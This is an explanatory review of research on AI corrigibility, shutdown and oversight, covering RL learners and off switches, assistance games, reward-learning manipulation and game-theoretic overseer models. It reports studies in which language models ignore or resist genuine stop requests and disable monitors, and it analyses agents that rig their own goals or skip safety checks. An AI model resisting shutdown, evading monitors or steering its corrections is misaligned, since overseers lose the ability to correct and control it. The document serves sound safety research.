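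Q-learning instead keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how good each action is in each state. At the optimum these estimates satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the weight on later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. When the supervisor halts the robot, the action that takes place is "stay", so the poor result lowers the estimate for "stay". The estimate for "go forward" changes only when the robot really does go forward, and then it reaches the goal. With γ = 1, the robot values the corridor at 10, the value of the best action there, and goes straight in.

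That equation does not include the override rule P_A. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values for a world without overrides, as long as every action takes place in every state infinitely often during learning. The best policy under those values ignores the supervisor and earns 5 here, although the robot could have earned 8.

Sarsa evaluates an action by what the agent does next, rather than by the best action it could take next. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the next action the agent's policy would choose, and like Q-learning it converges to the values for a world without overrides. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually takes place, so its values reflect future overrides.

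### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested these learners in 2021 on two very small grid worlds, adapted from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues. One is like the corridor, with a button that disables the off switch. The other has a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random move replaces the agent's chosen one 90% of the time.

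| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy (keeps whichever policies earn most) | Yes | No |

No learner behaved well in both. One that ignores overrides leaves the off switch alone, but it also ignores the damage it does to itself by drinking. (Virtual Sarsa's good behaviour with the switch was somewhat unstable, with individual runs switching back and forth during training.)

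A designer can get both right by deciding which changes count as overrides. If the learner records the action it chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid it. This works only when the change depends on the agent's choice in that state, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who judges the whole policy.

In another experiment, the supervisor's override depended on how the agent behaved in a simulation. Some learners adapted to the supervisor, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored the oversight and earned less reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two are still preferable because they leave flaws in the reward visible to the supervisor.

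Leike and colleagues had suggested that whether an agent ignores overrides depends on whether it learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns about its current policy and still ignores overrides. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar choice for agents that plan ahead. An agent can plan as though it will choose all its own future actions, or it can allow for changes to its later behaviour. An agent that plans the first way pursues a hypothetical objective, which may restrict how a designer can train it.

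### An objective with no solution

When the override depends on the policy, a learning objective may have no solution at all. Langlois and Everitt show this for empirical Sarsa with an agent that has three actions:

- "Finish" earns 2.
- "Crash" earns −2.
- "Carry on" earns 1 and brings the agent back to the same choice, with later rewards counting for 90% as much.

The supervisor lets the agent choose its action unless the agent's policy is to carry on with probability 1, in which case the supervisor substitutes "crash".

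Empirical Sarsa looks for a policy that always picks the best action, judged by what happens under that policy. If the policy is to finish at once, carrying on for one round and then finishing would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. This is better than the 2 from finishing at once, so the agent should carry on. The same is true of any policy that sometimes finishes. But if the agent always carries on, the supervisor intervenes, and one more round is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. The agent should then finish, but under a policy of finishing, carrying on is again better.

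In the inspection game, each side's best choice also kept changing in response to the other's, but the two sides could settle on choosing at random, with probabilities that left each indifferent between its options. That doesn't work here, because carrying on is clearly better than finishing at every probability below 100% and clearly worse at 100%.

Other objectives have problems too. An agent that maximises reward gets about 9.3 by carrying on 99% of the time, and can approach 10 by carrying on more often, but gets −2 if it always carries on. It therefore has no best policy. Q-learning's objective does have a solution, because it ignores the supervisor. It assigns carrying on a value of 10, so the agent always carries on, and the supervisor then makes it crash every time.

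### Language-model agents

These theorems don't carry over directly to AI agents built on language models. Developers mostly train such agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of a model's outputs according to the reward they receive. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, and found that it behaved differently from every other learner they had analysed. They left an explanation to future work.

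In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how seven recent models respond to requests to stop in the middle of a task. They ran 63,000 tests by inserting these requests into recorded sessions, and gave the models a tool for checking whether a request came from the trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on conversations with real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

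Some models checked a request, learned that it was genuine, and carried on anyway. This accounted for 61% of the failures in the developer conversations. Depending on the setting, models gave "the task comes first" as their reason in 12% to 26% of failures, as one would expect from an agent that counts a stop as a loss. But a stated reason may not be the real one, and on the command-line tasks the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious.

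Suspicion matters because an agent has to decide whether a command comes from its overseer. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of stop requests on the command-line tasks without the checking tool, and none with it. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files the models read. Fable 5 obeyed one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, obeyed 26.

Inserting the stop request from outside is close in practice to do(H = 0), so these tests measure obedience well. For the same reason, they can't show whether the model's own behaviour would have made a stop request less likely. The model may not even have produced the earlier part of the session.

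The wording of a shutdown request also strongly affects whether models resist it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4, and telling Grok 4 that the instruction outranked all others reduced its rate to 2%. In a reply that Thorstad cites, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence that models would resist a clear, well-explained request.

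A newer proposal resembles indifference but gives the AI an explicit option to refuse shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) rewards each action with the value the AI predicts for it if the AI refuses any shutdown request, plus a small bonus for accepting. In the corridor example, going straight to the goal and refusing to stop is worth 10, the detour 8, and going straight there while accepting interruptions 5. Under the new reward, going straight there and accepting earns 10 plus the bonus, the highest reward available. The AI also cares only about its immediate reward, so it has no reason to avoid shutdown to collect more later.

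Hudson tested this on a version of the off-switch grid with authorised and unauthorised interruptions. The agent with the transformed reward usually behaved as intended, while agents with ordinary rewards, or with extra rewards for being interruptible, almost never did. Hudson also instructed language models to follow the transformed goal, and they disabled a monitor far less often than models told only to pass their tests. That experiment changed only the instructions, and Hudson leaves training a model on the new reward to later work.

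### Influence that returns through training

Indifference changes what the AI gains from influencing the operator, but not how the operator responds to the AI. A mechanised graph still has an arrow from the AI's policy to the operator's rule. An operator who has gone a year without a useful report may stop looking for problems, whether or not the AI wanted that.

This change can then feed back into the AI's reward. Suppose the designer uses causal indifference but takes Rᴺ from a model fitted to operators' ratings of past jobs. At first, operators rate jobs at 7 on average, whether the reports are candid or merely reassuring. After some months of reassuring reports, they have stopped checking for faults and rate the same work at 8. A model fitted to the new ratings gives a reward of 8 for reassurance and 7 for candour. The AI learns to reassure and the operators give fewer stop commands,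 even though the AI's reward never depended on a command. The recommender had the same flaw when engineers fitted its click predictor to users who had already been influenced.

Choosing between finished systems can have a similar effect. Suppose a company tries out two indifferent AIs, one that sends reports and one that doesn't. Operators stop 40% of the reporting AI's jobs and 10% of the other's, so the reporting AI completes 60% of its jobs and the other completes 90%. A manager who keeps the more productive AI has selected for influence over the stop command, even though neither AI was aiming at it. The evolution strategy in the off-switch experiment selects in the same way.

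Overrides also determine what a learner observes. Q-learning ignores the supervisor only if the robot eventually carries out every action in every state. If the supervisor always halts the robot in the corridor, the robot never finds out what lies beyond, and its estimate for "go forward" stays at its initial value. Langlois and Everitt note that no general rule for the agent's policy can guarantee enough exploration, because the supervisor makes the final decision about which action is carried out.

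Hudson's guarantee that the transformation does not reduce performance assumes that two AIs that take the same action bring about the same results, even if their goals differ. Hudson expects this assumption to fail in practice, probably in the transformed AI's favour, because people may cooperate more readily with an AI that accepts correction. This policy-level influence would be welcome, but the basic calculation leaves out such effects of the AI's general character on the overseer.

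One way to stop the AI from gaining reward by influencing the people who rate it is to reward it according to the feedback they would have given if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse such a design. In the example, both kinds of report would again earn 7. The designer would have to estimate those ratings, either from operators who had never worked with the reassuring AI or from a causal model of how working with it changes people.

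## What changes when the human corrects the AI's goal instead of stopping it?

When a human corrects an AI's goal, the AI has to work out what the human wants instead, whereas it can obey "stop" without knowing why the human said it. Suppose someone returns an AI's draft letter with one sentence crossed out. They may have disliked only that sentence, or they may expect the AI to find others like it. The right interpretation depends on how this person makes corrections, and they may correct the draft differently if they know how the AI will interpret the correction.

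When the human corrects the AI's goal, the human has the private information and the AI has to interpret the correction. This reverses the roles in the approval game, where the human had to interpret the AI's requests.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard model, which later papers call an assistance game. A human and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the AI starts with a probability for each possible value and has to learn more by watching what the human does.

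In this model, the AI's goal is always to maximise the human's reward. A correction changes the AI's beliefs about θ, but not this goal.

In one example, a human and an AI make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the AI then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignored the AI would make two staples, worth 1.02. The AI would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the AI now concludes that the human values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

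### What a fixed human policy gives up

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, rely on a result that Shah and colleagues published in 2020. Once the human's policy is fixed, finding the AI's best response is the same as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which a single agent acts without seeing the whole state of its environment. The parameter θ becomes a hidden part of the state, and the human's actions become clues to it. If the human takes action a with probability π_H(a | s, θ) in state s, the AI updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

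P(θ | a, s) ∝ π_H(a | s, θ) × P(θ | s)

This is the substitution that worked for the off-switch game, with a hidden variable added. It is limited in the same way, because the modeller has to supply π_H. An obvious choice is the policy of a human who does the task as well as possible and ignores the AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games this policy isn't the human's best response to an AI that assumes it. In the office-supplies example, the human should make one of each item whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while a human who ignored the AI would do so only at exactly 0.5.

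"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes treating the human as an actor as crucial for modelling the human's incentive to teach. In the paper's simulations, an AI learned to move around a map from a simulated human's demonstrations. It learned more when the human chose routes that showed several rewarding areas than when the human went straight to the best one and stayed there.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also reduce the game to a single-agent problem, but they do it by imagining a coordinator who chooses both players' policies before the human learns θ. This finds the best pair of policies without needing a human policy as input, but it assumes that the human will follow the coordinator's plan. They acknowledge that people can't be programmed this way, and leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

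### A literal human and a strategic teacher

Suppose an AI is tidying someone's photo collection. The person is equally likely to want it to delete only blurry photos or both blurry photos and duplicates. They show what they want by deleting one photo. Deleting a blurry photo fits both goals, while deleting a duplicate fits only the second.

A literal human picks at random among the deletions that fit the goal. A strategic human deletes a duplicate whenever that fits, because it leaves no doubt about the goal. The AI can then act on its best guess, for a payoff of 1 if it has the right goal and 0 otherwise, or it can ask. Asking always reveals the goal but subtracts 0.2, leaving a payoff of 0.8.

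After seeing the human delete a duplicate, the AI knows the goal and gets 1. What it should do after a blurry photo depends on the kind of human it assumes:

1. If the human is literal, people with the first goal always delete a blurry photo and people with the second do so half the time. The probability of the first goal is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. Guessing is worth 0.67 and asking 0.8, so the AI asks.
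2. If the human is a strategic teacher, someone with the second goal would have deleted a duplicate. The AI is certain of the first goal and acts without asking.

| | Human is literal | Human is a strategic teacher |
|---|---|---|
| AI assumes a literal human | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| AI assumes a strategic teacher | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With a literal human, the first AI sees a duplicate deleted a quarter of the time and otherwise asks, so it gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. With a strategic teacher, it asks only half the time and gets 0.90. The second AI never asks, which is ideal with a strategic teacher. But a quarter of literal humans want duplicates deleted and happen to start with a blurry photo, and the AI then pursues the wrong goal without checking.

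The mistake is hard to catch because the AI is certain. In the off-switch game, an AI that was certain about the value of its action had no positive reason to wait for the human. An AI that assumes people are more strategic than they are can therefore lose the uncertainty that made it ask questions and accept oversight.

If the AI will meet both kinds of human, it should ask after a blurry photo unless at least half of the humans are strategic teachers. This threshold falls as the penalty for asking rises, from 78% at a penalty of 0.1 to 14% at 0.3. When the penalty exceeds one-third, the AI should guess rather than ask under either model of the human, so the choice of model makes no difference.

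So far, a modeller could have represented each human as a chance node with a different rule. Making the human a player helps to explain which rule people will follow. Suppose the effort of looking for a duplicate lowers the payoff by 0.2. If the AI asks questions, a person who wants duplicates deleted gets 0.8 by looking for one and 0.9 on average by deleting the first suitable photo that comes up, so they don't look. If the AI never asks, they get 0.8 by looking and only 0.5 by not looking, so they look.

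Both outcomes are equilibria: the AI asks and people correct it casually, with an average payoff of 0.85, or the AI doesn't ask and people correct it carefully, with an average payoff of 0.90. The AI's habit of asking affects how carefully people correct it, which is policy-level influence. But a designer who switched off the questions would get 0.75 until people noticed and became more careful.

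### Which assumption is safer?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the four payoffs in such a table always come in the same order, as long as both sides share a payoff. From best to worst, they are:

- a strategic teacher with an AI that expects one (1.00 in the example);
- a strategic teacher with an AI that expects a literal human (0.90);
- a literal human with an AI that expects one (0.85);
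- a literal human with an AI that expects a strategic teacher (0.75).

The proof takes three steps. The first pair does at least as well as the second because the AI responds optimally to a strategic teacher. The second does at least as well as the third because the teacher improves on literal behaviour when the AI expects literal behaviour. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the AI responds optimally to a literal human. The proof requires only that the teacher improve on literal behaviour, so the result also covers people who teach imperfectly.

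Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is more robust, since an AI that wrongly assumes a literal human scores 0.90, while one that wrongly assumes a strategic human scores 0.75. However, part of that gap comes from the humans, because strategic teachers get better results from either AI, and a designer can choose only the AI. In the photo example, the wrong assumption lowers the score by 0.10 with either kind of human, so the ranking alone isn't enough to decide which AI to build.

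Milli and Dragan's evidence from real people is more persuasive. It comes from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some people only had to score well, while others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. Milli and Dragan tested how accurately two simulated robots worked out which colours were safe. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed literal behaviour did at least as well as the other, although the difference was not statistically significant.

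One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it the way the model predicts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teachers fell to 90%. That was still better than the literal robot's accuracy in simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

A model that predicts people better will not necessarily fix this, because it can make the AI worse at inferring goals, as Milli and Dragan show. In their example, an AI treats two goals as equally likely, although the second is twice as common in the data. People with either goal take a certain action a third of the time. If the AI's model has those correct rates, the AI still treats the goals as equally likely after seeing the action. A less accurate model that puts the rate at two-thirds for the second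 goal compensates for the AI's mistake about how common the goals are, so the AI correctly favours the second goal.

### Corrections that can't change the AI's mind

An AI can also misunderstand what kinds of things the human might value. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies an AI that treats orders as evidence about θ and whose reward function may contain a programmer's sign error.

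In a simplified version of Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. One AI in ten has the sign error and calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers the risky action whatever θ is. An order can only give it information about θ, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the AI has the error and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each and add at most 1.9 to the average, so the human's expected payoff is negative.

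Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty AI treats the order as more evidence about θ and ignores it too. If the designers instead program the AI to obey shutdown orders directly, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else. This strategy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The benefit disappears if the AI can avoid the situations where the shutdown order works.

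Carey's negative result holds for every policy the human might adopt, so a strategic human would do no better than one following a fixed rule, and a more accurate model of how people give orders wouldn't help either. Earlier theorems about deferential AIs assume that the AI's hypotheses about the human's values include the true ones. A designer who doubts this needs a shutdown mechanism that works without the AI's agreement.

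### Training with a simulated human

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in very small settings. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them up to a version of the building game Minecraft. Only the human can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both the human and the AI can place and break blocks, and their shared reward goes up a point for each correct change and down a point for each incorrect one.

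The AI learned with a simulated human whose policy stayed fixed, so it was solving the single-agent problem described above. A neural network predicted the plan and the human's next action, and the AI used these predictions to compare possible moves. Laidlaw and colleagues call this method AssistanceZero.

They also compared eight ways of simulating the human. Models designed only to maximise reward predicted real people's actions badly and built much too fast. Models trained to imitate recordings of people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted actions reasonably well, built at a realistic speed, and tended to produce the best assistants. With the chosen model, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the simulated human took from 245 to 179.

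Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people build a house alone and with three different helpers:

| Helper | Average helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| AI trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| AI trained with AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone. The assistant responded well to corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. An assistant that treated the correction as a complete instruction would have left the rest in place.

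These results show that a fixed human model can be good enough to train a useful assistant, but they are weaker evidence about how people would adapt to that assistant. The human model was based on recordings of five people over 18 sessions, and the helper in half of those sessions was an experienced human player. In the later study, each participant built with each helper only once. After a month with the AI, people might start breaking a single block as a deliberate signal, and the original recordings might not contain that behavior.

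Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a system that learns from people's approval has an incentive to deceive them, and that assistance games remove this incentive because the AI's reward depends on the true goal. That advantage depends on the human and the AI sharing the same reward. In one variation, they rewarded an assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself, and warned that such an assistant could gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place more of the blocks.

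### Reaching an understanding in one round

In the photo example, the AI's best response to a literal human gives the human a reason to start teaching. Once the human teaches, the AI does best to stop asking, and the human then has no reason to change again. The process settles immediately, unlike in the inspection game.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) identifies a class of assistance games in which this always works. In these games, no action is among the teacher's best for two different goals, and taking any of these best actions doesn't reduce the payoff the pair could get if the AI already knew the goal. One round of the teacher and the AI reasoning about each other then leads to an optimal equilibrium, which can be computed about as easily as the best plan for an AI that knows the goal.

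Their example has the same structure as the photos. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The first possible shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. A block at the side fits either shape, and a block on top fits only the second. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is b, and it assumes a perfectly rational but literal human, its probability after seeing a block at the side is

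2b/(1 + b)

This probability is 2/3 when b is one-half, as in the photo example. When b is less than a third, the probability stays below one-half, so the robot completes the second shape. A block on top would also lead to the second shape, so a human who wants the first shape has no way to get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible. By contrast, a robot that expects the human to teach it takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, whatever it believed beforehand.

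In reply to Milli and Dragan, they argue that a robot that responds more strongly to what people do gives them more control, even if its model of the human is inaccurate. Their tests used simulated humans. The photo example shows that this added control can make the AI right less often. Suppose only 20% of people want just the blurry photos deleted, and the AI can't ask questions. An AI that assumes people are literal always deletes duplicates too. It is right for 80% of people, but the other 20% can never correct it. An AI that assumes people are teachers can be corrected by anyone who knows how to signal, but it is right only 60% of the time with literal humans.

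The literal assumption no longer has this flaw if the AI can ask the human a question, which lowers the payoff by 0.2. After a blurry photo, the AI's best guess is right only two-thirds of the time, so it asks. Everyone can then get what they want, and the average payoff with literal humans is 0.88.

### Learning over repeated rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies a human and an AI who start without a shared understanding and develop one over many rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts. The AI sees only that action, responds, and then learns how much reward they both received.

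Their algorithms guarantee an average reward that approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in general, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the algorithms may do better in many games.

The method works because the human changes strategy rarely while the AI adapts quickly. If both changed constantly, each would be learning from behavior the other had already abandoned. The AI doesn't need a model of the human's rule, but the guarantee holds only if the human follows a suitable algorithm. The result is therefore more useful for showing that two learners can coordinate than for predicting what a real person will do.

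The guarantee allows preferences to vary from round to round, but only if the sequence is fixed before the first round. It fails if preferences can depend on what has already happened. Suppose there are three possible preferences and only two signals for communicating them. In hindsight, some fixed code would have worked in at least two-thirds of rounds, because it could have left out the rarest preference. But an opponent who knows the history can always choose a preference that the human and the AI will fail to communicate at least half the time. The human and the AI so fall behind the best fixed code by at least one-sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

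An AI that changes people's tastes violates the assumption of a fixed sequence. However, the proof uses an opponent who picks the worst preference every time, and ordinary changes in taste may be much easier to follow.

### When people are still learning what they want

Assistance games usually assume that the human knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In each round, the human asks for one of several options, the AI decides which one the human gets, and the human finds out how good it was. The AI sees the requests but not how much the human enjoyed the result.

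Suppose someone choosing between a familiar café and a new one tries the new one on a bad day, then asks for the familiar one. An AI that assumes they know their own preferences, and always books the café they have requested most often, may book the familiar one forever. The person then never gets a second visit to the new café, which might have changed their mind. Chan and colleagues prove that this permanent mistake can happen even with a person who always asks for whatever has been best so far. The AI can avoid it by sometimes booking each café regardless of the person's requests, doing so less often over time, and otherwise booking the one they have requested most.

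Someone who chooses worse alone can be easier for an AI to help than someone who chooses better. Suppose a person repeats a choice after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. Alone, they keep choosing worse options some of the time. But an AI that receives their requests can infer from each one whether the last result was good. If results can only be good or bad, the AI can learn as well as if it had observed them itself.

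A fixed policy can represent such a person if it includes memory. How often the person requests each café depends on where the AI has sent the person before, so the modeller would be wrong to measure those frequencies and treat them as constant.

### Choosing whom to ask

In an assistance game, the AI may skip a question because it thinks it knows the answer. In some other designs, the AI has a reason to skip a question whose answer it would prefer not to hear. This can happen when the human's answer determines the AI's goal, rather than providing evidence about a goal that already existed.

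*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. The answer becomes the child's goal, whichever parent gives it. A successful banker gets a reward of 10 and a successful doctor gets 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so carried a penalty of 1, because the resulting reward of 10 − 1 = 9 is higher than the 1 from asking the father.

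Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the AI's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. They tested this on a small grid where a simulated agent could visit either parent, collect money as a banker, or pick up a stethoscope as a doctor. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. Until the agent asked a parent, it counted each career as half its goal.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent could predict that answer, but the answer counted only if it asked, so it avoided them and went straight for the money. By its own calculation this was worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the parents' standard it was worth −0.1, while going directly to the stethoscope would have been worth 0.9.

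Each parent in this model has a fixed answer that the agent can't change, but the agent still controls the correction it receives by choosing which parent to ask, or whether to ask at all. A fixed-policy overseer is therefore enough to show the problem. An office assistant that could send its plans to either a strict manager or a lenient one could control its correction in the same way. Modelling the overseers as strategic players would add their possible responses, such as the two managers agreeing to give the same answer.

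An AI can still manipulate its goal without changing the odds of each possible goal. In another example, a coin toss decides both which side an AI plays at chess and whether its goal is for White or Black to win. Before the toss, the AI can reverse the link between the coin and its goal. The odds of each goal stay at 50%, but the AI now always wants its opponent to win, which is easier to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, which they call uninfluenceability, under which the goal depends only on facts about the world that the AI can't affect. An assistance game meets this condition as long as θ is fixed and the AI treats answers as evidence about it.

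The remedy described earlier for ratings can make any learning process uninfluenceable. It uses the feedback people would have given if the AI had followed some default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an AI to pursue the goal that someone would have written and put in an envelope if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from it about what the person would have written. On the grid, the default was to ask the mother, so the agent learned to act on what she would say.

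This solution requires the designer to decide in advance whose answer counts and under what conditions. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the office assistant's designer lets either manager redefine its goal at any time, the assistant again has a reason to choose which manager to consult.

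## Is there a sound model between a fixed habit and a perfectly rational player?

In 1982, *Management Science* printed a debate about how to model another decision-maker. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey held that a player in a game should forecast the other player's choice like any other uncertain event. The game theorist John Harsanyi replied that this ignores what we know about how rational people choose. Several workable models lie between the two positions. They differ in whether the other player's rule depends on the first player's actual policy, and in where they stop the regress of "I think that you think that I think".

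### Forecast the other player or solve the game?

Kadane and Larkey's argument has four steps:

1. A rational person gives a probability to anything they are unsure of, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.
2. A player is unsure what the other player will do.
3. The player should therefore put probabilities on the other's choices and pick the best action given those probabilities.
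4. Nothing so far says what the probabilities should be. For that, Kadane and Larkey looked to subjects such as psychology.

On this view, a player can always model the other side as a chance node, and an equilibrium is at most one source of probabilities for that node.

Harsanyi (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued as follows:

1. Game theory's solution concepts, such as Nash equilibrium, describe what it means to act rationally when all players expect each other to be rational.
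2. If the players are rational and expect this of each other, that is information about what they will do.
3. Someone who forecasts without solution concepts throws this information away.

Harsanyi added that the theory can help people form reasonable expectations even about players who aren't fully rational.

Each side replied to the other once more in the same issue. Much depends on Harsanyi's second premise. "The other player is rational" is a belief, and one of Kadane and Larkey's players might give it a probability of 60%. A player who was sure of it would still have to work out what it implies, and it may imply very little.

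Suppose an AI is about to run a job overnight. It can do the full job or take a shortcut that skips the safety checks. The overseer has to either let the AI run or shut it down, without knowing which option it will choose.

| | Overseer lets it run | Overseer shuts it down |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the full job | AI 2, overseer 2 | AI 0, overseer 0 |
| AI takes the shortcut | AI 3, overseer −6 | AI −1, overseer 0 |

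If the AI takes the shortcut with probability q, letting it run is worth 2(1 − q) − 6q = 2 − 8q to the overseer. The overseer should therefore shut it down if q is above 25%. If the overseer shuts it down with probability s, the shortcut is worth 3 − 4s to the AI and the full job is worth 2 − 2s, so the AI should take the shortcut if s is below 50%. As in the inspection game, the only Nash equilibrium has both sides mixing, with q at 25% and s at 50%.

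Knowing that the overseer is rational doesn't tell the AI what they will do. A rational overseer lets the job run if they expect the AI to do the full job, and they might expect that because they think the AI fears a shutdown. Equally good reasoning leads to shutting the job down. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) shows that when the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on, their choices must meet a condition called correlated rationalizability. In the overnight job, both commands meet this condition.

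### Aumann's attempt to join the two views

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, accepted that players should assign probabilities to everything, including each other's choices. But he objected that Kadane and Larkey had ignored how each player must consider the others' reasoning about them. He argued that taking this into account leads back to a kind of equilibrium.

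One of Aumann's examples is the game of "chicken", in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. Suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so obeying gives an average of 4 and disobeying 3.5. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying 6. Neither driver can gain by disobeying if the other obeys, which makes this a correlated equilibrium. Each driver averages 5, compared with about 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where both choose at random.

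Aumann's theorem starts from a list of possible states of the world, each of which specifies everything, including what every player does. All players begin with the same probabilities for these states, called a common prior. Each player then learns something and chooses the best action given what they have learned. Aumann proves that the resulting pattern of actions is a correlated equilibrium. This follows because a player who can't do better by switching actions in any situation they might face can't do better on average either.

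In the overnight job, the theorem leaves only one pattern. Write P(full, run) for the probability that the AI does the full job and the overseer lets it run, and likewise for the other three outcomes. If both sides always choose well given what they know, then:

- P(full, run) ≥ 3 × P(shortcut, run), or the overseer shouldn't have let it run.
- P(shortcut, run) ≥ P(shortcut, stop), or the AI shouldn't have taken the shortcut.
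- 3 × P(shortcut, stop) ≥ P(full, stop), or the overseer shouldn't have shut it down.
- P(full, stop) ≥ P(full, run), or the AI shouldn't have done the full job.

Together these inequalities form a chain that begins and ends with P(full, run), so they must all be equalities. The AI therefore takes the shortcut 25% of the time and the overseer shuts it down 50% of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium.

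Common knowledge of rationality alone allows any behaviour here, and adding a common prior allows only one, so the result depends mostly on the common prior. Aumann defends this assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Without a common prior, the theorem is much weaker. In one of Aumann's examples, one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet with different priors both can expect to win 3.

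Hédoin's *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016) calls the common prior assumption controversial, and Frahm's *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (2016) argues that Bayesian rationality does not necessarily lead to correlated equilibrium. The assumption seems especially doubtful for an AI and its overseer. It would fail, for example, if the overseer had simply always expected the worst of machines.

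### Overseers who usually choose well

*Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, a comment on the 1982 debate, proposed models in which people are influenced both by rational analysis and by other things. The simplest such model is noisy-rational choice, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for the erring human in the off-switch game. In the overnight job, the probability of a shutdown is

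s = 1/(1 + exp(λ(2 − 8q)))

where λ measures how sensitive the overseer is to the difference between the options. With λ = 0 the overseer tosses a coin, and with a very large λ they almost never make a mistake.

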